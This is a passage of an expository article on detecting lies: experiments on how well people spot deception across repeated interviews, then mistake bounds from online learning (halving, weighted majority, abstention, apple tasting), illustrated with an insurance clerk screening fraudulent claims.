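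In an earlier experiment, *Efeitos de contingências aversivas sobre o comportamento de mentir* (Quinta, 2008), judges also did better than the measured cues could explain. Ten students worked as sellers in a mock shop for used mobile phones. They had learned about some phones beforehand and had to bluff about the others. The researchers measured eight kinds of behaviour, including pauses, head movements and gaze, and found no significant differences between honest and dishonest sales pitches. Yet the 181 people who judged the pitches could tell them apart. They may have relied on content, since a seller who doesn't know a phone has less to say about it. With only ten sellers, the measurements could also have missed real differences in behaviour.

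Quinta tested whether getting caught changes how a liar behaves. After one of the dishonest sales, an actor playing the customer came back to complain. The complaint did not visibly change the sellers' behaviour, and the judges did not rate pitches from before and after it differently. However, a complaint in a mock shop is a mild punishment, and Quinta concluded that the set-up needed adjusting to show clearly how punishment affects signs of lying.

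Doing very well in one session is weak evidence of lasting skill. In *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009), university students judged video clips in two sessions a week apart. When the clips showed adults giving true or invented accounts, the students' scores in the two sessions were not significantly correlated. Scores were highly reliable when the clips showed children answering yes-no questions about a misdeed, but the students still found lies hard to detect, so some people can be consistently better than others even when nobody is good at it.

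### Asking the same questions twice

A detector who meets a speaker again can repeat earlier questions and check the answers for contradictions. In several experiments, however, liars were about as consistent as people telling the truth. The psychologists Granhag and Strömwall, who ran some of these experiments, suggested that liars deliberately repeat the same story, while honest people reconstruct events from memory each time and make mistakes. Their participants were first interviewed right after the event and knew that more interviews would follow, so the liars had ample opportunity to rehearse.

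*Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* (Masip, Martínez et al., 2018) builds on an interview that makes a story hard to repeat. In the original test, 24 people committed a mock crime while 24 others carried out four harmless tasks. The guilty participants could ask an experimenter about the tasks to prepare an alibi, and everyone then claimed to have done them. The interview had 16 questions about the alibi, half on central facts, such as what the first task was, and half on minor details, such as how many chairs were in the office. The interviewer held a stopwatch and warned that slow answers could indicate lying. A week later, without warning, the participants had to answer the same questions again.

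Guilty participants gave less consistent answers and more evasive ones, such as "I don't remember". The researchers then classified each of the 48 suspects with a statistical rule based on the other 47. They also combined the two cues into a single score that counted an answer towards honesty only if it was the same both times and not evasive.

| Basis for the verdict | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
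| Interviewer's impression after one interview | 54% |
| Consistency between interviews | 69% |
| Evasive answers | 87% |
| Consistency and evasive answers combined | 94% |

The interviewers' verdicts correspond to a d′ of about 0.3, and those from the combined score to about 3.2. It would take about 110 interviews to reach 3.2 by adding up impressions as weak as the interviewers'. The strategic method needed only two interviews because its questions produced large differences between liars and honest people.

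Masip and colleagues next tested whether people could do as well as the statistical rule. They gave 475 students and 142 police officers the transcripts of both interviews with each of 12 suspects, half of them guilty. They told some groups to count consistent answers, evasive answers or both before giving a verdict. Accuracy in these groups ranged from 60% to over 90%, and those who used both cues did best. Readers without instructions still got about 75% right, apparently because they thought of using the same cues themselves. Police officers, including veterans, showed the same pattern as students.

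Repetition explains only part of these results. Evasive answers were a better guide than consistency, and a reader can spot an evasive answer in a single interview. The readers could also study both transcripts side by side, whereas the interviewers had to judge immediately after running one interview. The second interview also has to be a surprise, because a suspect who expects it can rehearse.

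Other ways of asking twice have had mixed results. Masip and colleagues report experiments by Leins and colleagues in which people described where they had been and also drew a map of it. Liars' drawings matched their descriptions less well than honest people's did. In two other experiments, people answered unexpected questions in three interviews, and liars were no less consistent than honest people. But the interviews took place almost immediately after one another and repeated the same questions, so the questions were unexpected only the first time and liars had little time to forget their answers.

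Honest people also forget, and someone trying to detect lies can look for that. Izotovas, Vrij and Strömwall (2020), in *Mnemonic techniques and lie detection*, used statements from people who watched a video of a staged burglary and described it truthfully or falsely, once immediately and again two weeks later. Truth tellers gave more detail than liars in both interviews, but the amount they gave fell more between the two, perhaps because liars did not realise how much an honest witness would forget.

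The researchers gave each of 92 readers one pair of statements and told half the readers about both patterns. The informed readers were right 58.7% of the time and the others 50.0%, but the difference was not significant. With only 46 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of ten or even twenty points. Informed readers did somewhat better on truthful statements (65.2% against 47.8%), but both groups recognised 52.2% of the deceptive ones.

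Readers could have used the cues to reach better verdicts. In the first interview, the average liar and the average honest witness differed by 1.08 to 1.47 standard deviations, depending on the type of detail. A reader who counted one type and knew the best cut-off would have been right about 71% to 77% of the time. But each reader saw only one person's statements, so could not know how much detail was normal, while Masip and colleagues gave their readers 12 suspects to compare. The informed readers said they had followed the advice, yet only 27% of all participants relied on valid cues when explaining their decisions. Many mentioned cues such as hesitation or a muddled order of events.

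### Liars get practice too

A long relationship also gives a deceiver time to improve. Bond and DePaulo found that judges were worse at recognising lies when speakers knew in advance that they would have to lie. Judges also find it harder to tell true descriptions of an action from false ones when speakers have rehearsed them three times instead of once, and are more likely to believe them, whether true or false.

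Kenrick (2023), in a thesis on deception as a skill, found that expert liars benefit from practice, but that even a lot of it doesn't produce expertise by itself. Focused, strategic lying helps more. Liars, like detectors, seldom get feedback in everyday life. When a lie goes unchallenged, the liar may never learn whether the listener believed it or was just being polite.

A speaker may get some of that missing feedback by talking with a familiar listener, watching for signs of doubt and adjusting the story. Interpersonal deception theory, which the communication researchers Buller and Burgoon set out in 1996, treats deception as an exchange in which speaker and listener respond to each other. *Does participation affect deception success* uses the theory to predict that deceivers do better in a face-to-face dialogue than in a monologue, even though a dialogue lets the listener ask questions.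 If that is right, more contact gives the listener more evidence, but each piece is less useful for spotting lies.

The square-root rule doesn't account for this, since it assumes every lie is as revealing as the first. Suppose instead that a speaker who always lies improves so quickly that the second lie has half the d′ of the first, the third has a third, and so on. Even a detector that weights every statement ideally will then never exceed about 55% accuracy. If the speaker improves more slowly, so that d′ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of lies told, accuracy keeps rising, but after 160 lies it is only 59%, compared with 90% under the square-root rule.

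## When is improvement guaranteed?

The experiments with feedback measured how much particular people improved, which was usually very little. In online learning, a branch of computer science, researchers study detectors whose update rule is known exactly, and can prove limits on how many errors these detectors will make. Most of these limits hold for any sequence of cases, even one that an opponent picks to cause as many errors as possible. They require the detector to start with a list of candidate rules for telling lies from truths and to receive feedback after every verdict on whether it was right.

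### Halving the list

Suppose an insurance clerk has a checklist of ten warning signs, such as a missing receipt or a date that doesn't match the police report. Some of these signs prove fraud and the others mean nothing, but the clerk doesn't know which are which. Each possible set of signs gives one candidate rule, which calls a claim deceptive if it shows at least one sign in the set. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such rules, including the one with no signs, which treats every claim as honest. Suppose also that one of these rules is always right, which is called the realisable case.

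The halving algorithm then works as follows:

1. The clerk applies every rule still on the list to the new claim.
2. The clerk adopts the verdict that most of these rules give.
3. Once the truth is known, the clerk crosses out every rule that was wrong.

If the first claim shows two of the ten signs, it is honest under only the 256 rules that include neither sign and deceptive under the other 768, so the clerk rejects it. If the claim was in fact honest, the clerk has made a mistake but can cross out the 768 rules that called for rejection. If it was deceptive, the clerk was right and can cross out the other 256.

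Every mistake removes at least half of the remaining rules, because the clerk sided with the larger group and that group was wrong. After m mistakes, at most N/2ᵐ of the original N rules are left. The perfect rule always stays on the list, so N/2ᵐ is at least 1, and therefore

m ≤ log₂ N

With 1,024 rules, the clerk makes at most ten mistakes, no matter how many claims there are. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) traces this kind of scheme back to work by Barzdin and Freivalds in 1972.

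No method can guarantee fewer than ten mistakes with this checklist. An opponent could send in ten claims, each showing a different single sign, and make the truth the opposite of the clerk's verdict every time. Some rule on the list fits whatever pattern results.

Doubling the list raises the limit by only one mistake, so it is 19 for a million rules and 29 for a billion. Computing time is a bigger obstacle. A checklist of 30 signs gives more than a billion rules, and the clerk would have to apply every rule still on the list to each claim.

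### Mistake trees

Log₂ N is useless as a limit when the list of rules is infinite. The computer scientist Nick Littlestone found a replacement in the late 1980s. In a small example of how it works, a detector judges speakers only by their pauses, which last one, two or three seconds. Its four rules are to call a speaker deceptive after a pause of at least one second, at least two, at least three, or never. An opponent starts with a two-second pause and chooses the next one based on whether the first speaker was deceptive.

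| Truth about the two-second pause | Next pause | Truth about the next pause | Rule that fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 1 second | Deceptive | At least 1 second |
| Deceptive | 1 second | Honest | At least 2 seconds |
| Honest | 3 seconds | Deceptive | At least 3 seconds |
| Honest | 3 seconds | Honest | Never |

The four rows are the paths through a mistake tree with two levels. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), which applies the idea to programs that check the reasoning of language models, explains that such a tree describes an opponent's strategy. The opponent waits for each verdict, makes the opposite true and follows the matching branch. Because each path has a rule that fits it, the opponent can force two mistakes without violating the assumption that one of the rules is perfect. The Littlestone dimension of a set of rules is the number of levels in its deepest complete mistake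 tree.

A detector can also keep its mistakes down to that number. Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm works like halving, but it adopts the verdict of whichever of the two groups of rules has the larger Littlestone dimension, not the one with more rules. If that verdict is wrong, the surviving rules always have a smaller dimension than the whole set had before, which *Model Theory and Machine Learning* (2018) identifies as the essential point of the proof. The dimension therefore equals the number of mistakes that the best non-random detector makes in the worst case. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) shows that the dimension is at most log₂ N for a finite list of N rules, because halving achieves that bound.

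Some infinite lists of candidate rules are very easy to learn. If exactly one policy number belongs to a fraudster, there is one candidate rule for each possible number. A detector can trust everyone until its first mistake, which reveals the fraudster. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar set as an example with a Littlestone dimension of 1.

A single cut-off for pause length can be impossible to learn with a guaranteed limit on mistakes. If the detector times pauses with unlimited precision, an opponent can always produce one that is longer than every pause known to be honest and shorter than every pause known to be deceptive. The dimension is therefore infinite.

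Rounding pause lengths restores the limit on mistakes. With 100 possible lengths, a detector can learn a cut-off with at most six mistakes. If lies fall within a band, the detector has to find both a lower and an upper end, and the limit is 11. In *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, Daga and Ramu (2026) give the formula for this second limit. They also show that the obvious method, waiting for a first example inside the band and then searching for each end separately, isn't quite the best. With seven possible values, an opponent can force this method into five mistakes, when four are enough. But on random sequences, Daga and Ramu's optimal method makes more mistakes on average than the obvious one, so the method with the best guarantee doesn't always give the best results in ordinary use.

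Another solution is to restrict the opponent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, describe a result by Haghtalab and colleagues for opponents who can't choose the exact next case. Such opponents can only choose a fairly spread-out range of cases, from which the next one is drawn at random. Against them, a detector can learn even a precise cut-off, in the sense that its excess errors per round shrink towards zero.

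### When no rule is perfect

Few cues to lying are reliable enough to give a perfect rule. If every rule is wrong at least once, halving may eventually cross out the whole list. Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm avoids this by reducing a rule's influence after an error instead of crossing it out. All rules start with a weight of 1, and the detector adopts the verdict with the greater total weight. Whenever that verdict is wrong, the detector multiplies the weight of each rule that was wrong by a fixed number β between 0 and 1.

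The proof is short. Take β = ½. When the detector makes a mistake, rules with at least half of the total weight were wrong, and they lose half of it, so the total falls to three quarters of its previous value or less. After m mistakes it is at most N(¾)ᵐ. If the best rule has made M mistakes, it still has a weight of at least (½)ᴹ, and one rule can't weigh more than all of them together. Rearranging gives

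m ≤ 2.41 (M + log₂ N)

If the best of 1,024 rules makes five mistakes, the detector makes at most 36. But a rule that is right 70% of the time, like Hartwig and Bond's statistical formulas, makes 3,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds. The detector's limit is then 7,252 mistakes, more than you would expect from tossing a coin.

A milder penalty can bring the factor of 2.41 down towards 2, but not below 2 if the detector's verdicts are predictable. If the list contains only "always honest" and "always deceptive", an opponent who can predict each verdict can make all of them wrong. One of the two rules is wrong at most half the time, so the detector makes at least twice as many mistakes as that rule.

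Littlestone and Warmuth therefore also give a randomised version. In each round, the detector picks one rule at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and adopts its verdict. It then lowers the weight of every rule that was wrong, whether or not its own verdict was right. An opponent may know all the weights but can't know which rule the detector will pick. The expected number of mistakes is at most

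(ln N + M ln(1/β)) / (1 − β)

As β approaches 1, the factor multiplying M approaches 1 as well, so the detector's error rate can come as close as one likes to that of the best rule. The price is that a mild penalty takes longer to reduce the influence of bad rules. With the best compromise for T rounds, the expected regret, or excess of the detector's errors over those of the best rule, is at most

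√(T ln N / 2)

This is a theorem from a textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, and *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates it. For 1,024 rules and 10,000 rounds, it limits the extra errors to 186, using a penalty that takes about 7% off a rule's weight for each error. A detector that doesn't know in advance how many rounds there will be can lower the penalty over time. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves a limit of √(T ln N) for this case, or 263 extra errors.

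The table shows what the first of these limits is worth when the best of 1,024 rules is right 70% of the time.

| Rounds | Maximum expected extra errors | Guaranteed average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 28% |
| 100 | 19 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 59 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 186 | 68% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,862 | nearly 70% |

Judges in the feedback experiments typically heard about 20 statements. With 1,024 rules to choose from, the algorithm guarantees no useful level of accuracy after 20 rounds. That doesn't explain why feedback helped people so little, because people don't use this algorithm and the experimenters weren't choosing the worst possible sequence. But the formula does suggest why telling judges which cues to watch might help. With only two rules, the limit after 20 rounds falls to 2.6 extra errors, and the guaranteed accuracy rises to 57%.

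Better algorithms can't improve these figures much. According to *Model Theory and Machine Learning*, no detector can guarantee an expected regret below √(dT/8), where d is the Littlestone dimension and T is the number of rounds. The ten warning signs have a dimension of 10, so over 10,000 rounds no detector can guarantee fewer than about 112 extra expected errors.

Regret compares the detector with one fixed rule, but the best rule may change when a new kind of fraud becomes common. Littlestone and Warmuth therefore keep every rule's weight above a small share of the total, so that a rule that has done badly can recover quickly. Each change of best rule then adds a number of mistakes roughly proportional to log N.

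### Forecasts instead of verdicts

If the clerk has reason to think that some rules are more plausible, those rules can start with more weight. The term ln N in the limits on mistakes then becomes ln(1/w), where w is the best rule's share of the total starting weight. The limits are therefore lower if the best rule starts with more than an equal share.

The same quantity appears when a detector gives probabilities instead of verdicts. A Bayesian detector starts with a set of possible patterns, each of which assigns a probability to a lie given the cues and the history so far. Its forecast is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how plausible each pattern is to the detector. After learning whether the statement was a lie, the detector multiplies each pattern's weight by the probability that pattern gave to the actual outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

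Let w be the starting weight of the true pattern. Because the true pattern is part of the average, the detector gives any sequence of outcomes at least w times its true probability. The logarithm of the true probability divided by the detector's probability is therefore never more than ln(1/w). The expected value of that logarithm is the relative entropy, a measure of how far a forecast is from the truth, and the relative entropy for a whole sequence is the sum of the expected values for the individual rounds. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* derives the result:

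total expected relative entropy ≤ ln(1/w)

This holds for any number of rounds. If w is 1/1000, the total is at most 6.9. Let p be the true probability of a lie in a given round and q the forecast. The relative entropy in that round is at least 2(p − q)², so a forecast that is off by 0.1 adds at least 0.02 to the total. The expected number of such rounds is therefore at most about 345 (6.9/0.02), even if the detector continues forever. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* gives the limit on the summed squared errors, and *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* shows how to turn such a sum into a number of rounds.

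Greater precision or certainty raises the limit. For forecasts that are off by 0.05 or more, it is about 1,380 rounds. The figure of 345 is also only an average over possible outcomes. To be 99% sure of the number of rounds that are off by 0.1, a detector has to allow for about 10,600, according to a theorem in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013).

An accurate forecast can still be uncertain. In the earlier example with pauses as the only cue, if half of all speakers lie, the correct forecast after a long pause is only a 67% chance of a lie.

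### What the detector needs

All of these results measure the detector against its own list of rules or patterns, so at least one item on the list has to be good. If the best rule is right 54% of the time, 10,000 rounds of learning guarantee an accuracy of only 52%. A longer list adds few mistakes, so it makes sense to include rules that use many kinds of evidence, such as the content of a claim and records that the clerk can check.

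Minimising total errors can also be a poor goal when lies are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 claims are lies. A clerk who believes every claim makes only 100 errors, which is within the 186 that the regret bound allows even if the best rule on the list is perfect. The clerk can therefore meet the guarantee without catching a single lie. Counting each missed lie as a hundred errors doesn't help, because the regret bound and the clerk's error count both grow a hundredfold. More claims do help, but it takes about 35,000 before the bound rules out believing all of them. A clerk who knew that one of the rules was perfect could use halving and make at most ten mistakes, but the regret bound is for someone who doesn't know this.

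The detector also needs feedback on the claims it accepts, as well as those it rejects. In the policy-number example, Raman and colleagues show that the worst-case number of mistakes grows with the number of rounds if the detector learns the truth only after accusing someone.

The results for the realisable case hold even if an opponent chooses which cases come up, but they require one rule to be right about every case as it appears to the detector. Speakers can break this condition by changing their visible features to suit the current rule. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) gives an example in which halving is then wrong in every round.

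### Mistakes that cost too much

A limit of ten mistakes does not determine when they happen. The clerk may make all ten in the first week or one a year for a decade, and Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, point out that there is no limit on how late the last one might come. The bounds also give a false claim for a bicycle the same weight as one for a factory. Someone using halving could be right about thousands of small claims and wrong about the only one large enough to bankrupt the company.

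Li and colleagues studied "knows what it knows" learning, in which a detector can answer "I don't know" and then find out the truth, but must never give a wrong verdict. For the clerk, answering "I don't know" could mean sending the claim to an investigator. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes the approach as giving mistakes an infinite penalty and abstentions a finite one.

The simplest method is similar to halving. The clerk crosses out every rule that has been wrong, but gives a verdict only when all the remaining rules agree. Since the perfect rule is among them, a unanimous verdict must be right. When the rules disagree, the clerk investigates and eliminates at least one of them, so N rules require at most N − 1 investigations.

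For 1,024 rules, that means up to 1,023 investigations, compared with ten mistakes for halving. The true number can be lower, but the difference is still large. If a gang files claims that each show exactly five of the ten warning signs, there are 252 possible combinations. Even if every claim so far has been deceptive, the clerk can't be sure about a new combination, because a rule made up of the five signs missing from it would have been right about all the earlier claims and would classify the new one as honest. The clerk therefore has to send all 252 combinations to the investigator.

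Allowing even one mistake greatly reduces the number of abstentions needed. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, show that a detector that may make k mistakes needs at most (k + 1)N^(1/(k+1)) abstentions. For k = 1 and 1,024 rules, the clerk asks for an investigation whenever at least 32 rules disagree with the majority, and otherwise follows the majority. Each investigation removes at least 32 rules, so at most 32 can occur before the first mistake. After that mistake, fewer than 32 rules remain, and the clerk can avoid another by asking for an investigation whenever they disagree.

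| Mistakes allowed | Maximum number of investigations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 |

Sayedi and colleagues have an even better method for the warning signs. The clerk labels a claim deceptive if it has a sign already known to prove fraud, and honest if all its signs are known to be meaningless. Otherwise, the clerk rejects the claim if it has two or more signs of unknown meaning and asks for an investigation if it has one. Each investigation settles the meaning of one sign. Each mistake is the rejection of an honest claim, which reveals that at least two signs are meaningless. Twice the number of mistakes plus the number of investigations therefore can't exceed ten. In the worst case, the clerk makes five mistakes with no investigations, needs ten investigations with no mistakes, or falls somewhere in between.

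This result differs from the example with 252 investigations because the clerk now takes a risk by rejecting a claim with five unknown signs. Rejection is right for every claim in the gang's series.

Some trade-off also remains when most cases come from a fixed source and an opponent can only add others. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves that, for any α between 0 and 1, some opponent can force either on the order of Tᵅ wrong verdicts or on the order of T¹⁻ᵅ needless abstentions.

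Unanimity is too strict a test when the candidate patterns give only probabilities. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a cautious Bayesian learner for this case. It imitates a demonstrator, such as an experienced fraud investigator, and keeps a weight for each model of how the demonstrator decides. In each round, it considers only the models with the most weight and gives each possible action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator.

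Suppose three leading models estimate the chance that the investigator would reject a claim at 90%, 80% and 60%. The learner rejects the claim with a probability of 60% and accepts it with a probability of 10%, the lowest of the three estimates for each action. In the remaining 30% of cases, it queries the investigator. These queries become rarer as the models' estimates converge.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom would leave once the recommendations clearly stopped matching their taste. The learner started with 531,441 possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 rounds, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. The proved limit on questions is much weaker. It limits the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking, and here it is above 10⁵⁰ if all the models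 start with equal weight.

The number of questions such a learner needs depends on how the wrong models differ from the true one. If half of them make a different prediction for the next round, a single answer can nearly double the true model's weight. If each wrong model differs from the true one in a different round, each answer rules out only one model, and N models may require about N questions. The second case would apply to a list of possible deceivers who each behave honestly until one particular occasion.

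Caution also doesn't make the learner better than the investigator it imitates. If the investigator can barely tell lies from truths, a perfect imitation will be just as bad. Cohen and colleagues have to assume that the investigator's true way of deciding is among the models, which they acknowledge is often unrealistic.

Plaut and colleagues study a learner for which a single mistake may be a catastrophe. The learner can ask a mentor what to do, and it tries to maximise its chance of getting through all T rounds without a catastrophe. In general, if it asks in only a shrinking share of rounds, a catastrophe can be almost certain, even if the mentor would always have avoided it. But if the set of policies the mentor might be following has a finite Littlestone dimension, the learner can bring both its rate of asking and its total additional risk of catastrophe towards zero as the number of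 rounds grows. This result also assumes that an action that is safe in one case is nearly as safe in similar cases. A detector can rely on that assumption only if its measure of similarity separates honest claims from false ones designed to resemble them.

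## What if the detector seldom finds out whether it was right?

Most mistake bounds assume that the detector learns the truth after every verdict. In many jobs, whether it learns the truth depends on the verdict. A fraud investigator learns whether the claims under investigation were honest but hears nothing more about the claims that were approved without one. A lender, by contrast, sees whether borrowers repay their loans but never learns which of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

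### How a false belief survives

Suppose a lender groups applicants by occupation, and 90% of the applicants in every occupation are honest and repay. The lender starts with one loan to each occupation and keeps lending to it as long as more than half of its borrowers have repaid. Even this seemingly lenient rule shuts out one occupation in five in the long run. Half of these are shut out when the first borrower defaults, and the rest when defaults later equal repayments. The lender makes no more loans to these occupations, so it gets no new evidence that could correct the mistake.

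A lender who trusts an occupation too much soon notices the losses. An investigator is more likely to discover unjustified suspicion, because the resulting investigations clear the innocent. Unjustified trust can last indefinitely because it doesn't prompt an investigation.

Investigators can't measure how well they are doing. Suppose that 80 of 100 investigated claims turn out to be false and that another 9,900 claims went unchecked. The investigator caught every lie if all the unchecked claims were honest, but only one in five if 320 of them were false. The records would be the same in both cases, so the investigator can't use them to calculate the hit rate or d′.

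### Apple tasting

Researchers call this problem apple tasting, after the example of a packing plant worker who has to pick out bad apples by their appearance. The worker can bite into an apple to find out whether it is bad, but then it can't be sold. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) applies the model to credit card fraud, where a company has to investigate a payment to learn straight away whether it is fraudulent.

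In the formal version, the detector judges one case in each of T rounds. It learns the truth after only one of its two possible verdicts, which is "deceptive" for the investigator and "honest" for the lender. Wrong verdicts of either kind count as mistakes.

The halving algorithm can fail completely when the detector seldom finds out whether it was right. With full feedback, an insurance clerk who has 1,024 candidate rules, one of them perfect, makes at most ten mistakes. If the clerk learns the truth only by investigating, a gang can keep sending a type of false claim that most of the rules accept. The clerk pays every time and never crosses out a rule. To avoid this, the clerk must sometimes investigate a claim that looks honest, just to learn whether it is.

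Helmbold, Littlestone and Long proposed doing so at random. Whenever halving would accept a claim, the clerk investigates it anyway with a probability of √(M/T), where M is the largest number of lies that halving could miss with full feedback. For M = 10 and T = 10,000, the probability is about 3.2%. Raman and colleagues give a proof that adds up two costs:

- The random checks waste at most 316 investigations on average, which is 3.2% of 10,000.
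- The clerk pays an average of about 31 false claims before a check exposes one. Ten such discoveries are enough to find the perfect rule, so the clerk misses at most 306 lies on average.

The total is 622 mistakes, or roughly 2√(MT). More frequent checks would waste more investigations, and less frequent ones would let more lies through.

When no rule is perfect, Raman and colleagues give each rule a weight that shrinks when the rule is wrong, and combine this with random checks. With the same numbers, the clerk investigates each claim with at least a 1.9% probability. The clerk sees only some of each rule's errors, so each visible error has to count for more. If a claim had a 5% chance of being investigated, an error revealed by investigating it counts as 20.

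| 1,024 rules, 10,000 rounds | Truth after every verdict | Truth after one verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on mistakes if one rule is perfect | 10 | 622 |
| Limit on extra mistakes if no rule is perfect | 186 | 745 |

Selective feedback therefore does the most harm when one of the rules is perfect. Without a perfect rule, it only quadruples the limit on extra mistakes. If the best rule is right 70% of the time, the guaranteed average accuracy falls from 68% to about 63%.

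Grant and Leslie study Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method that needs no fixed rate of checks. The detector keeps a probability distribution over how much each cue matters. In each round, it draws one set of weights at random from that distribution and acts as if those weights were correct. While the detector is uncertain, the draws vary a lot, so it sometimes investigates when it would not have done so using its best guess of the weights. These extra investigations become rarer as evidence accumulates. With d cues, the expected regret grows no faster than √(dT log T), provided the detector's initial distribution is a fair description of the possibilities.

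Some of the necessary checks can also happen because missing a fraud costs more than investigating a payment. In Grant and Leslie's model, if an investigation costs 1 and a missed fraud costs 20, any payment with more than a 5% chance of being fraudulent is worth investigating. Most payments just above that threshold are honest, so the company routinely learns about honest customers too.

### Which verdict brings the truth

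The clerk's checklist of ten warning signs, some of which prove fraud while the others mean nothing, also gives 1,024 rules, but here an investigator loses nothing from selective feedback. The investigator checks every claim that shows a sign not yet known to be meaningless. Each needless investigation proves at least one more sign meaningless, so there are at most ten needless investigations, and no lie gets through.

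A lender with the same checklist finds out whether an applicant is honest only by trusting them. Suppose the lender trusts everyone who could be honest under at least one remaining rule. An opponent can send a liar with all ten signs, then liars with each set of nine, and so on down to single signs. The lender trusts all 1,023 of them, because each loss shows only that at least one of that liar's signs proves fraud. Over 10,000 rounds, the lender would get a better guarantee by trusting a random 3.2% of doubtful applicants and rejecting the rest.

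Raman and colleagues show that when one rule is perfect, an investigator's worst-case number of mistakes can grow in three ways.

| Growth over T rounds | Example |
|---|---|
| Stops at a fixed number | Any finite list of rules |
| In proportion to √T | One fraudster among an unlimited number of policy numbers |
| In proportion to T | A cut-off for pauses timed with unlimited precision |

With full feedback, the first mistake exposes the fraudster, so mistakes don't grow in proportion to √T. Without that feedback, the clerk might ignore the first 100 claims from each policy number and investigate the next one. Over 10,000 claims, this causes at most about 100 needless investigations and 100 missed lies. Investigating sooner would waste more effort on honest customers, while waiting longer would let more lies through.

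### Learning without random checks

Random checks limit mistakes only on average, and an opponent who can predict the checks can avoid them. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, Chase and Mehalel (2025) found a non-random method for every list of rules that a detector can learn with full feedback.

The clerk keeps a weight for each rule and raises it whenever the rule flags a claim that the clerk accepts. The clerk investigates a new claim when the rules that flag it have enough combined weight. If the claim is honest, the clerk crosses out all the rules that flagged it. With 1,024 rules and 10,000 claims, the clerk accepts about 32 claims flagged by the same half of the rules before investigating the next one. If only a single rule flags the claims, the clerk accepts about 316 first. The clerk therefore investigates sooner when many rules flag the same claims, but repeated flags from a single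 rule also lead to an investigation eventually.

The number of mistakes grows no faster than √(L·T·log T), where L is the Littlestone dimension and T is the number of rounds. The log T appears because a list of about Tᴸ rules can reproduce every pattern of verdicts from the original list over those rounds, even if the original list is infinite. For some lists, no method without randomness can do better, but random checks lower the limit to about √(LT). The constants in the proof are also large. For a billion rules and a million claims, the bound is about 38,000 mistakes, compared with 29 for halving with full feedback.

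Randomness helps even more when the best rule is sometimes wrong. Suppose the best rule makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds. An opponent can divide the rounds into ten batches of 1,000, with a different rule flagging every claim in each batch and all the other rules accepting them. If the clerk investigates more than 100 claims in every batch, the opponent can make them all honest, and the clerk makes over 1,000 mistakes. If the clerk investigates 100 or fewer in some batch, the opponent can make the investigated claims in that batch honest and the other 900 or more false. The rule that flagged the whole batch then makes at most 100 mistakes, while the clerk makes at least 900. This strategy works only if the opponent knows in advance which claims the clerk will investigate, and random checks prevent that.

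### Choosing what to check first

An investigator with a stack of claims can read them all and start with whichever seems most useful. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) study detectors with this freedom in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*. They give the example of a company that reads all its job applications before deciding whom to interview.

For some lists of rules, the detector makes far fewer mistakes when it chooses the order in which it judges speakers. If deceivers are exactly those who pause for longer than some cut-off, an opponent who chooses the order can keep the detector making mistakes forever. But if the detector chooses, it can start with the longest pause and work down. It then makes only one mistake, because the first honest speaker it investigates shows that everyone with a shorter pause is honest too.

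Choosing the order helps much less with the policy numbers. Suppose 100 customers have each filed 100 claims, and at most one customer is a fraudster. Devale and colleagues consider an opponent who includes a fraudster with a probability of about 66%. A clerk who investigates nobody then misses an average of 66 lies. A clerk who investigates one claim from each customer until the fraudster turns up also makes 66 mistakes on average, and giving up partway leads to even more.

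Devale and colleagues find that the number of mistakes over n cases can grow in four ways. It can stop at a fixed number, keep growing but no faster than log n, grow roughly as √n, or grow in proportion to n. The detector can learn whenever the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way, is finite. This is often true even when the Littlestone dimension is infinite. The detector then makes at most 2√(VC·n·ln n) + 1 mistakes, which is 608 for 10,000 cases and a VC dimension of 1.

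### When the truth comes late

A fixed delay in learning the truth adds only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose a clerk always learns the truth about a claim before judging the hundredth claim after it. A company could rotate claims among 100 clerks, so that each learns the truth about their last claim before judging their next. If there are 1,024 rules and one of them is perfect, each clerk makes at most ten mistakes, and together they make at most 1,000, however many claims arrive.

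Delays that keep growing are much harder to handle. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) gives an example in which a forecaster predicts one coin toss once, the next ten times, the third 100 times and so on, always before seeing the result. The coins could stand for insurance brokers, each equally likely to send in only honest claims or only false ones. The clerk has to judge all of a broker's claims before learning which kind they were.

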